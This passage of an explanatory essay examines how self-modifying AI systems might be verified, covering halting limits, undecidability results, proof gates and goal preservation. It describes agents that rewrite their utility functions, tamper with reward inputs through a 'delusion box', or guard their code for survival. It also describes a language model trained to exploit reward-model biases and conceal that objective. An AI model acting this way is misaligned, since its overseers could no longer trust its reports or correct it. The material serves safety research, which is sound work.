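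Finishing in time is no evidence that the timetable is good, and past running times may not predict how long the routine will take on new cases. A routine that has taken 20 minutes every evening so far might need five hours on the next one. The limit only ensures that the clinic learns of the overrun after an hour, and the clinic still needs another way to get a timetable, such as keeping the old routine as a backup.

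A time limit can also do damage by stopping the routine partway through a change. Suppose the routine moves a patient from Tuesday to Thursday by deleting the first appointment and then adding the second. If the limit stops it between these steps, the patient has no appointment. If the limit stops it while it is overwriting its own code, the clinic may be left with part of the old program and part of the new one.

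Designers can often prevent this by letting a program work on a copy, which replaces the original in one step once the work is complete. This works only for things the designer can copy. A program can't unsend a message to a patient, and a robot that stops while carrying someone may drop them. The Linux kernel has a milder version of the problem, because it needs to release whatever an eBPF program had reserved when the program fails partway through. The Linux Plumbers Conference talk listed the lack of automatic clean-up as an obstacle to stopping programs early.

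A self-modifying system must also keep the time limit outside the part it can change. Otherwise, a new routine could come with its own limit, just as the clinic's routine can come with its own scoring rule.

### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed that every AI system should be certain to halt, because people could then check its other properties. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), keeps the argument and adds a more detailed proposal for a utility function. Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves acceptably, and conclude that designers should build systems from parts and operations with proven properties.

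They start with a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. They assume that someone has already written a correct judge, so they set the specification check aside. A filter runs the judge on the AI model's output. If the judge returns "true", the output goes through. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a default output for which the judge is known to return "true".

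For the clinic, the judge could require that no doctor has two patients at once, and the default could be an empty timetable. The filtered system would then never double-book a doctor, however bad the model was, but the clinic could not operate if it received the default every day. The filter also requires the model to halt, because the judge cannot examine an output that never arrives, and the judge itself must halt too.

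Melo and colleagues also consider checking the model in advance. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size. If the input has L bits, one can run the model on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply the judge to each result. For 20 bits that is about a million cases, but for 1,000 bits it is about 10³⁰¹. The filter needs much less computation because it judges only the outputs that the model produces in use.

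Running the model in a loop can remove the guarantee that the computation halts. A language model generates text piece by piece and stops when it produces an end marker. Nothing ensures that it will produce one, so developers also set a maximum length. Some developers extend the output of reasoning models by inserting the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, because more reasoning improves the answers. An agent program calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds back the results. Each call finishes, but the agent as a whole may not. If the judge is supposed to examine the agent's final output, the judge may never receive it.

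Running the judge after every call doesn't fully solve this. It may be fine for the clinic's agent to send a patient a reminder, but not to send the same reminder every minute all night. A judge that checks each message separately would approve all of them. To catch the problem, the judge needs a record of what the agent has already done and a rule that covers the whole sequence.

To make the agent halt, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop, or a hidden parameter in the model that forces a fixed final output after enough rounds. They would also keep the number of final states small, perhaps about 32, so that experts could examine each one. In the journal version, they propose a utility function with a cost for time:

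U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a time penalty that keeps rising and eventually exceeds every possible reward. If no reward is greater than 1,000 points and the penalty after t minutes is e^(0.1t) points, no state reached after about 69 minutes can give a net gain.

The counter is much more convincing than the utility penalty. A penalty gives a system a reason to stop, but it leads to halting only if the system maximises U and can work out in time that stopping is best. A bug in its planning could keep it running, and a self-modifying system could create a successor without the penalty. Melo and colleagues suggest a utility function that changes itself each time the system uses it, so that the penalty grows without a separate clock. This would complicate the goal-preservation check, which would have to distinguish the intended changes from all the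 others.

### Does halting make everything else decidable?

A property is decidable if some procedure always correctly answers whether a program has it. Melo and colleagues claim that once halting is decidable for a system, its other properties become decidable too, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation. This is true if the input length and the number of steps both have fixed limits, because one can then run the program on every possible input and check the results.

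Even when programs are known to halt on every input, no general procedure can decide whether they ever produce a given output if the inputs can be of any size. For any machine M, we can build a program that takes a whole number n, simulates M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then or 0 if it has not. This program always halts because it simulates only n steps. It outputs 1 for some n exactly if M eventually stops. A procedure that could decide whether each such program ever outputs 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

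The judge in this example is very simple, since it only has to reject the output 1. We can test n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and if M stops, we will eventually find out. But if M never stops, we will test forever and never be able to conclude that the program is safe. The filter still works, because it can replace each 1 with a 0 when it appears, but we cannot decide in advance whether it will ever have to.

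So halting on every input is not enough to make a program's properties decidable. In the example, the running time grows with n. If a program always stops within k steps and reads at most one bit per step, it reads at most k bits of input, so there are only finitely many cases to check. A counter like the one Melo and colleagues propose can therefore make an agent's properties decidable in principle, if it limits the total number of steps, not just the number of rounds.

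A realistic agent would need an enormous amount of computation, though. An agent that runs for 1,000 rounds and receives 1,000 bits in each could face 2 to the power 1,000,000 different histories. Melo and colleagues contrast a number of this size with 2⁸⁰, which they suggest is tractable, but even 2⁸⁰ cases would take about 38 million years at a billion per second.

### Agents that are meant to keep running

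Many useful programs should never halt as a whole. The clinic wants its booking program to work every day for years, and a program that controls a ventilator must not shut down because its counter has run out. Melo and colleagues compare halting to biological mortality and suggest that AI systems need similar limits. Such limits may suit an agent with a single task, but one that provides a continuing service needs different guarantees.

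Every decision can finish in time even if the outer loop runs forever, as long as each round has its own ranking function, which resets to a high value when the next round begins. If a clinic can prove that planning its timetable never takes more than an hour, it will have a timetable every morning for as long as the system runs.

A time limit on each decision can also make a command to stop take effect. If the program checks for the command between decisions and no decision takes more than five minutes, it will stop within about five minutes. The part that checks for the command must be outside the code that the program can rewrite, and stopping must leave things in a safe state. A ventilator, for example, should hand over to a backup before it switches off.

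Both guarantees have to hold again after every self-modification. Even then, each successor could make its decisions on time but leave the real work to the next one, and the work would never get done.

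## What undecidability does and does not rule out

A planning routine that finishes on time every evening could still wipe the patient list, so the clinic would like to check that a new routine will never do this before installing it. No procedure can determine this correctly for every program. The theorem behind this limit is much narrower than the conclusion some researchers draw from it, that nobody can verify advanced AI systems.

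### From halting to harm

According to Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property depends only on what a program computes, meaning the output it returns for each input, if it returns one at all. One example is "always returns a valid timetable". The property "has fewer than 100 instructions" is not semantic, and anyone can check it by counting. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

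The proof turns any such procedure into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a procedure D could decide for every program whether it always returns a valid timetable, and let q be a routine that does. To find out whether some program m halts on input w, we could then do the following:

1. Write a new program N. When N receives a patient list, it first runs m on w and ignores the result, and then runs q on the list.
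2. Note that if m halts on w, N always reaches its second part and returns the same timetables as q. If m never halts on w, N never returns anything.
3. Give N to D. If D answers "yes", m halts on w, and if D answers "no", it doesn't.

Since no procedure can solve the halting problem, D cannot exist. Some properties, such as "never returns a timetable with a clash", hold for a program that never returns anything. For these, q must be a routine that lacks the property, and D's answers then mean the opposite about halting.

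The theorem covers only a program's outputs, and a program could produce a good timetable but delete the patient list along the way. The same construction works for deletion. Let N run m on w in a sealed area of memory where m cannot touch the list, and then delete the list. N deletes the list exactly when m halts on w, so a perfect deletion checker would also solve the halting problem.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) applies this argument to AI far more intelligent than people. It argues that containing such an AI would require a checker that solves the harming problem, which is to decide whether running a program R on data D will harm humans. The checker must not harm anyone itself, so the paper assumes that it examines the program in isolation. A checker that was always right could determine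 whether any program T halts on any input I, because we could give it a program that runs T on I and then harms people. No program can do this for every T and I, so the paper concludes that total containment is impossible in principle.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about containing powerful AI, notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. In the 2016 preprint of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence would contain a program able to run every other program. An ordinary laptop also meets this assumption, apart from its limited memory, so the argument has little to do with superintelligence. People still prove useful things about the software on laptops.

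### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

A checker could avoid mistakes by declining to answer the hard cases. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, studied checkers of this kind in a peer-reviewed paper for FORC 2026, a symposium on responsible computing. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. In every case, it either answers correctly or abstains.
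- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Their 2025 preprint, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, used "safe" for accurate and "AGI" for human-level reasoning. The new terms are better, since a system that never makes a false claim can still do a lot of harm.

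The simplest version of the proof works like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. A is a checker that always returns an answer, and G is a program that runs A on G itself, loops forever if A returns "always halts", and otherwise halts. Either definite answer would be false, so an accurate A must return "don't know", and G then halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore conclude that G halts, but A cannot return that answer without being wrong.

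A similar program deletes the patient list if A classifies the program as harmless, and otherwise does nothing. If A is accurate, this program never deletes anything, but A cannot classify it as harmless. The proof about harm requires that A always finishes and does no harm itself.

The human advantage in this theorem comes from the assumption that A is accurate. A could work out just as easily that G halts if A is accurate, but only the person is allowed to assume that A is accurate and conclude that G halts. If A is inaccurate and answers "always halts", G runs forever and the person is wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that designers could add the fact that G halts to A's knowledge, but this creates a new checker with its own version of G.

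Time limits don't remove the difficulty either. For any number of steps T, one can write a program that asks A whether it will still be running after T steps, and stops if A answers "yes". If A gave that answer early, the answer would be false. So A must abstain or spend nearly T steps on a question that a person who trusts A can settle in a few lines. For some programs, then, an accurate checker can hardly do better than running the program and waiting. (A related theorem covers checkers that need only be roughly right about probabilities.)

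Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that programs that call the checker on themselves may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose. This is plausible for self-improving systems, whose code may well include the checker, but a program written to do the opposite of the checker's verdict would still be an odd improvement to propose.

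### Changes and neural networks

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. A rule Φ takes any program x and produces its successor, Φ(x). The question is whether the change preserves x's status, meaning that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. No procedure can decide this for every x if the following conditions hold:

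- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
- Programs that compute the same thing have successors that compute the same thing.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, "the next change preserves its status" is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies. The second condition is quite restrictive, because a system that edits its own source code will usually edit two differently written programs in different ways, even if they behave identically.

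Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, even for a program already known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be safe, unless the system's changes no longer affect its behaviour. This doesn't follow, and one of the paper's own examples contradicts it. In that example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the rule produces successors that answer at most one input. Every successor is therefore unsafe, including the successor of a program known to be safe. The question is undecidable for programs in general only because we cannot always tell whether the original is safe.

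The claim does hold for some other rules. Suppose the successor starts by taking the program that the old one returns for input 0 and running it on its own text. Then the successor of even a certified program may get stuck, and deciding whether it does amounts to solving the halting problem. So some kinds of self-modification can't be checked in general. The paper acknowledges that its theorem may not apply to a system that chooses from a small, fixed set of permitted changes.

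*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026), also a preprint, examines the problem of determining whether a system gives an acceptable output for every permitted input, where a formal rule defines which outputs are acceptable. This problem is undecidable for systems that can run any program, by Rice's theorem, but it is decidable and NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, which perform a fixed amount of computation on each input. A procedure that solved an NP-hard problem quickly in every case would also yield quick solutions to thousands of difficult search problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

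Katz and colleagues proved the NP-hardness result in 2017 for networks whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, so a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off units. In the worst case, an exact checker may have to go through a large share of them.

Agarwal concludes that no checker can be sound (never certify a bad system), complete (certify every good one) and fast on all systems and inputs, although a checker can have any two of these properties. Part of the argument is that a fast checker can examine only finitely many inputs. This is true of a checker that only runs the system and looks at the results, but one that reads the code or the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, just as a short proof shows that Euclid's method stops for every pair of numbers.

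### Choosing programs that come with proofs

All the undecidability results are about procedures that must be right about every program in an infinite class. For one particular program, the question always has a correct answer, "yes" or "no", and a program that prints that word gets it right. Finding the right word is the hard part, but no theorem rules that out for the routine the clinic wants to install. Likewise, no procedure can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution, but 2x = 7 clearly has none.

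*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a preprint, proves the "impossibility of sound-and-complete self-certification". The theorem rules out a procedure inside an AI system that would correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is generally intelligent. It does not show, as its name might suggest, that an AI system could never establish whether it is generally intelligent itself.

The clinic would like a gate that always reaches a decision, never admits a bad routine and never refuses a good one. Rice's theorem rules out having all three, but the clinic can have the first two if it accepts that the gate will refuse some good routines. A gate that refused everything would meet this standard but be useless. A proof gate is more useful, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, because its checker only has to check a finite proof, not work out how the routine behaves.

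The clinic can also ask for routines that are easy to prove things about. For example, it could require every candidate to be written in a language that has no instruction for changing the patient list. A simple program can check this from the routine's text, and a routine that passes cannot delete the list as long as the language works as described. The Linux kernel's verifier similarly rejects programs that it cannot show to be safe.

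Similarly, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, states that the containment argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety in future AI systems.

Even a very small proof checker can confirm a theorem about a program of any size once someone else has found the proof, so a supervisor that only checks proofs need not be as general as the AI it supervises. Gumbau Mezquita argues that AI systems supervising one another would never produce a final guarantee, because the supervisor of a general AI would have to be just as general, and therefore just as hard to verify. That premise may be true of a supervisor that has to discover for itself what the other system will do.

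The objection that many useful programs don't come with proofs is harder to answer. A programmer can write a sorting routine with a proof in mind, but training a neural network produces millions or billions of numbers and no explanation of why they work. A designer who is free to choose a provable program may still not have one that performs the task. How often this happens is an empirical question that Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

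### Why finite memory helps so little

Every real computer has finite memory, and the halting problem is decidable for a closed machine with a fixed amount of memory. A memory of N bits can be in 2ᴺ states. If the current state determines the next, a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. After 2ᴺ steps it must have either stopped or repeated a state. We could therefore find out whether the program halts by running it for 2ᴺ steps.

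This is useless in practice. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. A program that uses its memory as a counter can pass through nearly all of them before it stops or repeats one. At a billion steps a second, this would take more than 10²⁴⁴⁹ years. Real programs are also rarely closed, because they receive new inputs and can often use storage on other machines.

Gumbau Mezquita raises this problem against Melo and colleagues, who want to make AI verifiable by ensuring that it halts. Checking a single finite system is decidable, but for some specifications it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Chess is also finite, so every position has a correct evaluation, but nobody can calculate them all. If the guarantee has to hold for hardware of every size, the general question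 becomes undecidable again, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

The clinic could avoid both problems with a proof that doesn't depend on memory size. The argument that the appointment-swapping routine must stop is the same for 20 patients as for 20,000, and it doesn't require listing the states. The guarantee depends on finite memory only when no such proof is available, and then the only option is usually a search that is far too long to carry out.

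### What a proof gate turns away

People draw opposite conclusions from these theorems. The preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites several of them to argue that general guarantees about complex AI systems may be unavailable. If so, a proof gate would look hopeless. But Großmann also calls the theorems "general worst-case results" and accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Melo and colleagues start from the same undecidability but propose building only systems with provable properties.

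The pessimistic conclusion also requires that most changes worth making can't be proved good. The theorems don't rule out a policy of admitting only provably good changes, though this policy will reject some good ones. Rice's theorem guarantees that a sound gate which always reaches a decision will refuse some good programs, but it doesn't establish whether these are curiosities like G or most of what a self-improving system would try.

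A small experiment by Agarwal illustrates how a sound checker can fail to certify good cases. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The checker used interval bounds, starting with the range of each input and calculating lower and upper bounds on the values each layer could produce. This is fast and never certifies a region wrongly (apart from rounding errors), but the bounds can be too wide. If x is between 0.5 and 1, for example, the method places x − x between −0.5 and 0.5, although the answer is always 0.

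The checker certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but no larger ones. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. The rest of the region was not necessarily safe, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. NP-hardness does not explain the refusals, because 32 units divide a two-dimensional region into at most 529 pieces, and the network's output is linear within each piece, so an exact checker could easily go through them all. The refusals therefore reflect the limits of one quick method, and a better checker might have certified more.

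A proof gate can refuse many real improvements. Suppose the clinic's search produces 1,000 candidate routines, of which 100 would be improvements. The proof gate admits only the five improvements for which it can find proofs. A test gate admits 90 of the improvements but also mistakenly admits 1% of the other 900, which makes nine bad routines. If each improvement adds one point a day, each bad routine subtracts c points a day, and the effects simply add up, the proof gate gains 5 points a day and the test gate gains 90 − 9c. The test gate gains more as long as c is below about 9.4.

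If a bad routine loses the clinic only two or three appointments a day, insisting on proof is a poor choice because it gives up 85 improvements to avoid a much smaller loss. But if one of the nine bad routines could wipe the patient list or weaken the gate itself, it might do more damage than all 90 improvements could make up for. The calculation also depends on how many improvements the proof gate admits, which here is five. With better axioms, better proof search or routines written with proofs in mind, it might admit 50, and the clinic would then be better off with the proof gate whenever c was above about 4.4.

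Much also depends on which property the gate requires a proof of. Suppose a candidate uses a neural network to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Perhaps nobody can prove that this will lead to more kept appointments next year, so a gate that requires proof of improvement would reject it. But the clinic could put the network behind a filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose. The guarantee against double-booking would then need no proof about the network, though the clinic would have to run trials to find out whether the timetables are better.

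## Checking that a changed agent keeps its goal

A filter can stop a new routine from double-booking a doctor, but it doesn't show which goal the routine pursues. A routine that measures success by appointments booked instead of appointments kept could pass the filter every night. Perhaps the clinic doesn't need to check for this, because a sufficiently capable program would protect its goal by itself.

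### Why an agent might protect its goal

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that a system with a goal has a strong reason to improve itself, because a faster algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. A change that subtly alters the goal also affects everything the system does afterwards, and the results could be terrible by the standards of its current goal. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. An agent that foresees this has a reason to guard its utility function.

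The argument requires the agent to foresee how the change will affect its later behaviour and to judge that future by its present utility function, not the one it would have after the change.

Even then there are exceptions, and Omohundro lists three. A utility function can refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as its stored function has the value zero. Storing the function may take so much memory that the agent does better by deleting parts it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict may also gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing this to its opponents, which makes its threats credible. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on how dealing with other agents can complicate the argument in this way. Blackmail is unlikely to work on an agent that truly prefers a large loss to giving in.

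### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems and showed when it fails. In their model, an agent takes an action at each step and receives a percept, its sensor input. The history hₜ lists all actions and percepts up to step t. A policy picks the next action based on the history, and the utility u(h) of a history h lies between 0 and 1. The agent's beliefs give the probability of each percept. Utility one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.

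To allow self-modification, the model gives every action two parts, one that acts on the world and one that chooses the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent starts with u₁ and chooses u₂, then u₃ and so on. In another version, the agent chooses its next policy directly. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what real agents can do.

At the first step, each of three kinds of agent maximises the expected value of a different sum:

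- The hedonistic agent uses u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …, so it judges each step by the utility function it will have afterwards.
- The ignorant agent uses u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, and predicts the histories as if its present policy would make all later decisions.
- The realistic agent uses the same sum as the ignorant agent, but predicts the histories from the policies that its successors will actually follow.

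Suppose the clinic's program has to plan Monday and Tuesday, and u₁ is the share of appointment slots that patients use. Monday's reminders have already gone out. The program has three options:

- It can keep its code, in which case patients use 80% of the slots on both days.
- It can delete the code that sends reminders. This frees up computing time for a better timetable on Monday, when patients use 90% of the slots, but without reminders they use only 30% on Tuesday.
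- It can replace u₁ with a function that always returns 1. Monday stays at 80%, but any timetable now satisfies the program, and it leaves Tuesday empty.

With no discount for Tuesday, the agents value these options as follows:

| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the code | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Delete the reminders | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
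| Always return 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function, the ignorant agent deletes the reminders, and the realistic agent keeps its code. The last column also shows what the clinic would actually get, so only the realistic agent serves the clinic well.

The theorems generalise these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal whatever else the agent does, because the switch earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses the bug to set its own utility to 1. In the example with the reminders, the hedonistic agent wrongly expects them to continue, but the theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its successors correctly.

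An ignorant agent doesn't care which successor it creates, because it expects its present policy to continue whichever one it creates, so it values the first and third options equally. It deletes the reminders only because that brings an extra gain on Monday. Without that gain, it might still damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every successor acts as well by u₁ as the first policy would have. Suppose the first policy chose a successor that would act worse after some percept. Every percept has nonzero probability, so the expected total utility would be lower than if the agent had kept its policy. This contradicts the assumption that the first policy is optimal. The same reasoning applies to each later successor.

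The realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for instance into faster code that makes equally good decisions. Bill Hibbard's earlier theorem in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and show that a realistic agent can break ties in any way without harm. The Gödel machine reasons like a realistic agent, since it replaces its utility function only if it can prove that the change is useful according to its current one.

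### Taking over the reward signal

An agent can keep its utility function and still tamper with the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem would not stop the chess program from altering the chessboard software so that it reports wins. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected almost all systems to protect their utility measurements from corruption.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau argued that many agents would corrupt these measurements themselves. They imagined a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its inputs before receiving them. An agent whose utility is its reward can then set the reward to the maximum of 1 at every step.

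They also work out when the agent would use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it can earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent earns the maximum reward of 1 whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). For example, an agent that earns 0.8 honestly will use the box once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists.

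Agents that pursue something other than reward can also misuse the box. One of their agents has a goal defined by what it observes, such as winning a game, so it can use the box to show itself a win. Another tries to predict its inputs and uses the box to make them predictable. In his talk, Omohundro suggests defining utility by what should happen in the world instead of by an internal counter. That is good advice, but an agent learns about the world only through its inputs, so the definition has to cover what counts as misleading evidence.

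A fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has no reason to use the box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explains that an agent cannot surprise itself with information it has put in the box. An early version of his agent could still mistake noise for knowledge and watch a detuned television forever. Knowledge is also the wrong goal for most purposes. A clinic, for example, doesn't want its booking program to experiment on patients to learn which of them keep their appointments.

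In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring let agents modify their own code. An agent could make itself permanently unable to pursue its utility function, which they call mortality. They then combined this with the delusion box and let the environment alter the agent's code too. In a simple case, where the only alternative to the agent's code is a program that gives itself no reward, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. It gets full reward as long as its code is intact, so it protects its code, but not for the sake of anything its designers wanted. The equivalence covers only this case, and Ring and Orseau call most of these results statements and arguments rather than theorems.

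### What the theorems assume

All of these agents base their decisions on an explicit utility function. The clinic's original program fits this description because its scoring rule is a piece of code. But a program can contain a scoring rule without using it to choose timetables, and then preserving the rule achieves nothing.

The realistic agent must also know what each modification will do. Suppose the clinic's program underestimates how much reminders matter and expects patients to use 75% of Tuesday's slots without them. It then values deleting the reminders at 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.65, which is more than 1.6, so it deletes them even though its reasoning is realistic. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the agent has this knowledge and that a better theory would have the agent learn it.

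Their guarantee covers only the actions that the agent chooses. A successor may behave badly in situations that could arise only if the agent had acted differently. If a hardware fault or a person causes the agent to take a different action, the successor may end up in one of those situations.

The theorem also assumes that utility and percepts depend on what the agent does in the world and not on which utility function it contains. This rules out Omohundro's self-referring function and the revenge case, where other agents read the utility function and react to it. So the exceptions don't contradict the theorem, but the theorem won't apply to an agent that has to negotiate with others who can inspect its code.

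Full rationality is the least realistic assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values or an inaccurate model of the world, or discount the future incorrectly. It shows that self-modification is no longer harmless for such agents. Their performance can fall exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goal can gradually lose it.

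Omohundro's argument and these theorems also concern what an agent would choose. The clinic still can't tell whether a particular successor has the old goal, or whether its program values the future realistically in the first place.

### When nobody has written the goal down

If the scoring rule is code, the clinic can compare its text before and after a change. Two different programs may compute the same function, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can always tell whether they do, but the clinic can avoid this problem by requiring the text to stay identical.

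A trained neural network contains no such text. Developers write down a reward or an error measure, and the training software uses it to adjust the weights, but the finished network contains only weights that did well by that measure. Suppose the clinic trains a network to maximise kept appointments, and nearly all of its regular patients turn up. The network might learn to favour regular patients and get the same training scores as one that learned to predict who will come. The two networks would behave quite differently when new patients register.

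Comparing the weights doesn't help much either. Further training can change every weight in the network slightly, and those changes don't show whether its goal has changed. The clinic has to infer the goal from what the network does or from patterns of activity inside it.

Behaviour alone can never identify a utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for the function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. A network that triple-books unreliable patients is therefore optimal for some utility function. To infer a goal from behaviour, one has to assume that some goals are more plausible than others and that the network won't behave differently outside the tests.

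### How well people can find a model's goal

The best direct evidence on identifying goals comes from a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the language model using behavioural tests, tools for examining its internal workings, and its training data.

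Several teams found the hidden objective and the biases it exploited. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. This suggests that overseers of self-improving AI should keep the training data behind every change, including data that the system generates itself. Finding a planted objective is also easier to score than finding a natural one, because nobody could confirm that auditors had correctly described a goal that a model developed by accident. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing techniques, also uses models with hidden behaviours.

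Looking inside the network might eventually make the check less dependent on behaviour. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, that tracks whether the model's present approach is likely to achieve its goals. When they pushed the activations towards high value (likely success), the model corrected itself less, and when they pushed them towards low value, it backtracked and tried other approaches.

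This measures the model's estimate of its own success, not its goal, so two booking systems with opposite goals could both have high estimates. But Jiang and colleagues also found that preference training, which rewards some answers over others, can raise the internal value of a rewarded behaviour, even one as arbitrary as using a certain word. If this works in larger models, a clinic might notice that a new version of its network had begun to treat triple bookings as a sign of success. That would be a useful warning, but it would not prove that the rest of the goal was unchanged.

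### Whether goals survive further training

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each of the 54 runs started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and remained stable, even in one run with more than 100 rewrites.

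This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Stroganov measured the values expressed in the prompts, not the models' behavior. The weights also never changed, so the same network wrote every version and could restore any value lost in an earlier rewrite.

One part of Stroganov's study comes close to how a realistic agent would judge a successor. Five of the models, while still using an old prompt, compared answers written under that prompt and a new one without knowing which was which. Their verdicts pointed the same way overall as those the same models gave with no prompt. The standard of judgement may therefore have come mostly from the unchanged weights.

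Training that changes the weights can do more damage, even unintentionally. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models trained to show compassion for animals. After ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness, their compassion scores were more than one standard deviation below those of a base model without the compassion training. After fine-tuning on coding, the scores did not differ significantly from the base model's, so there was no clear sign that the added compassion had survived. The paper also discusses the possibility that fine-tuning suppresses earlier values without destroying them. A behavioural test might not distinguish suppression from destruction, but the difference matters if later training could bring the old values back.

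*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to strengthen a model's beneficial traits, then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before the reinforcement learning on harmful data. On a set of misalignment tests, the earlier version's score fell by 0.36 and the later one's by 0.08. The falls were 0.46 and 0.07 on questions about alignment, and 0.27 and 0.16 on compliance with a written specification of model behaviour.

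The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits caused the difference or any reinforcement learning would have had the same effect. A fall of 0.08 from one round of harmful training could still become serious over many such rounds.

Neither paper tested a system that repeatedly chose its own training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether goals persist when language-model systems revise and reuse their own improvement methods over many successive updates. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes monitoring each round with several measures of drift and penalising violations of fixed constraints. The monitoring could detect some changes early, but only those that affect at least one of the measures.

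### When the original goal was wrong

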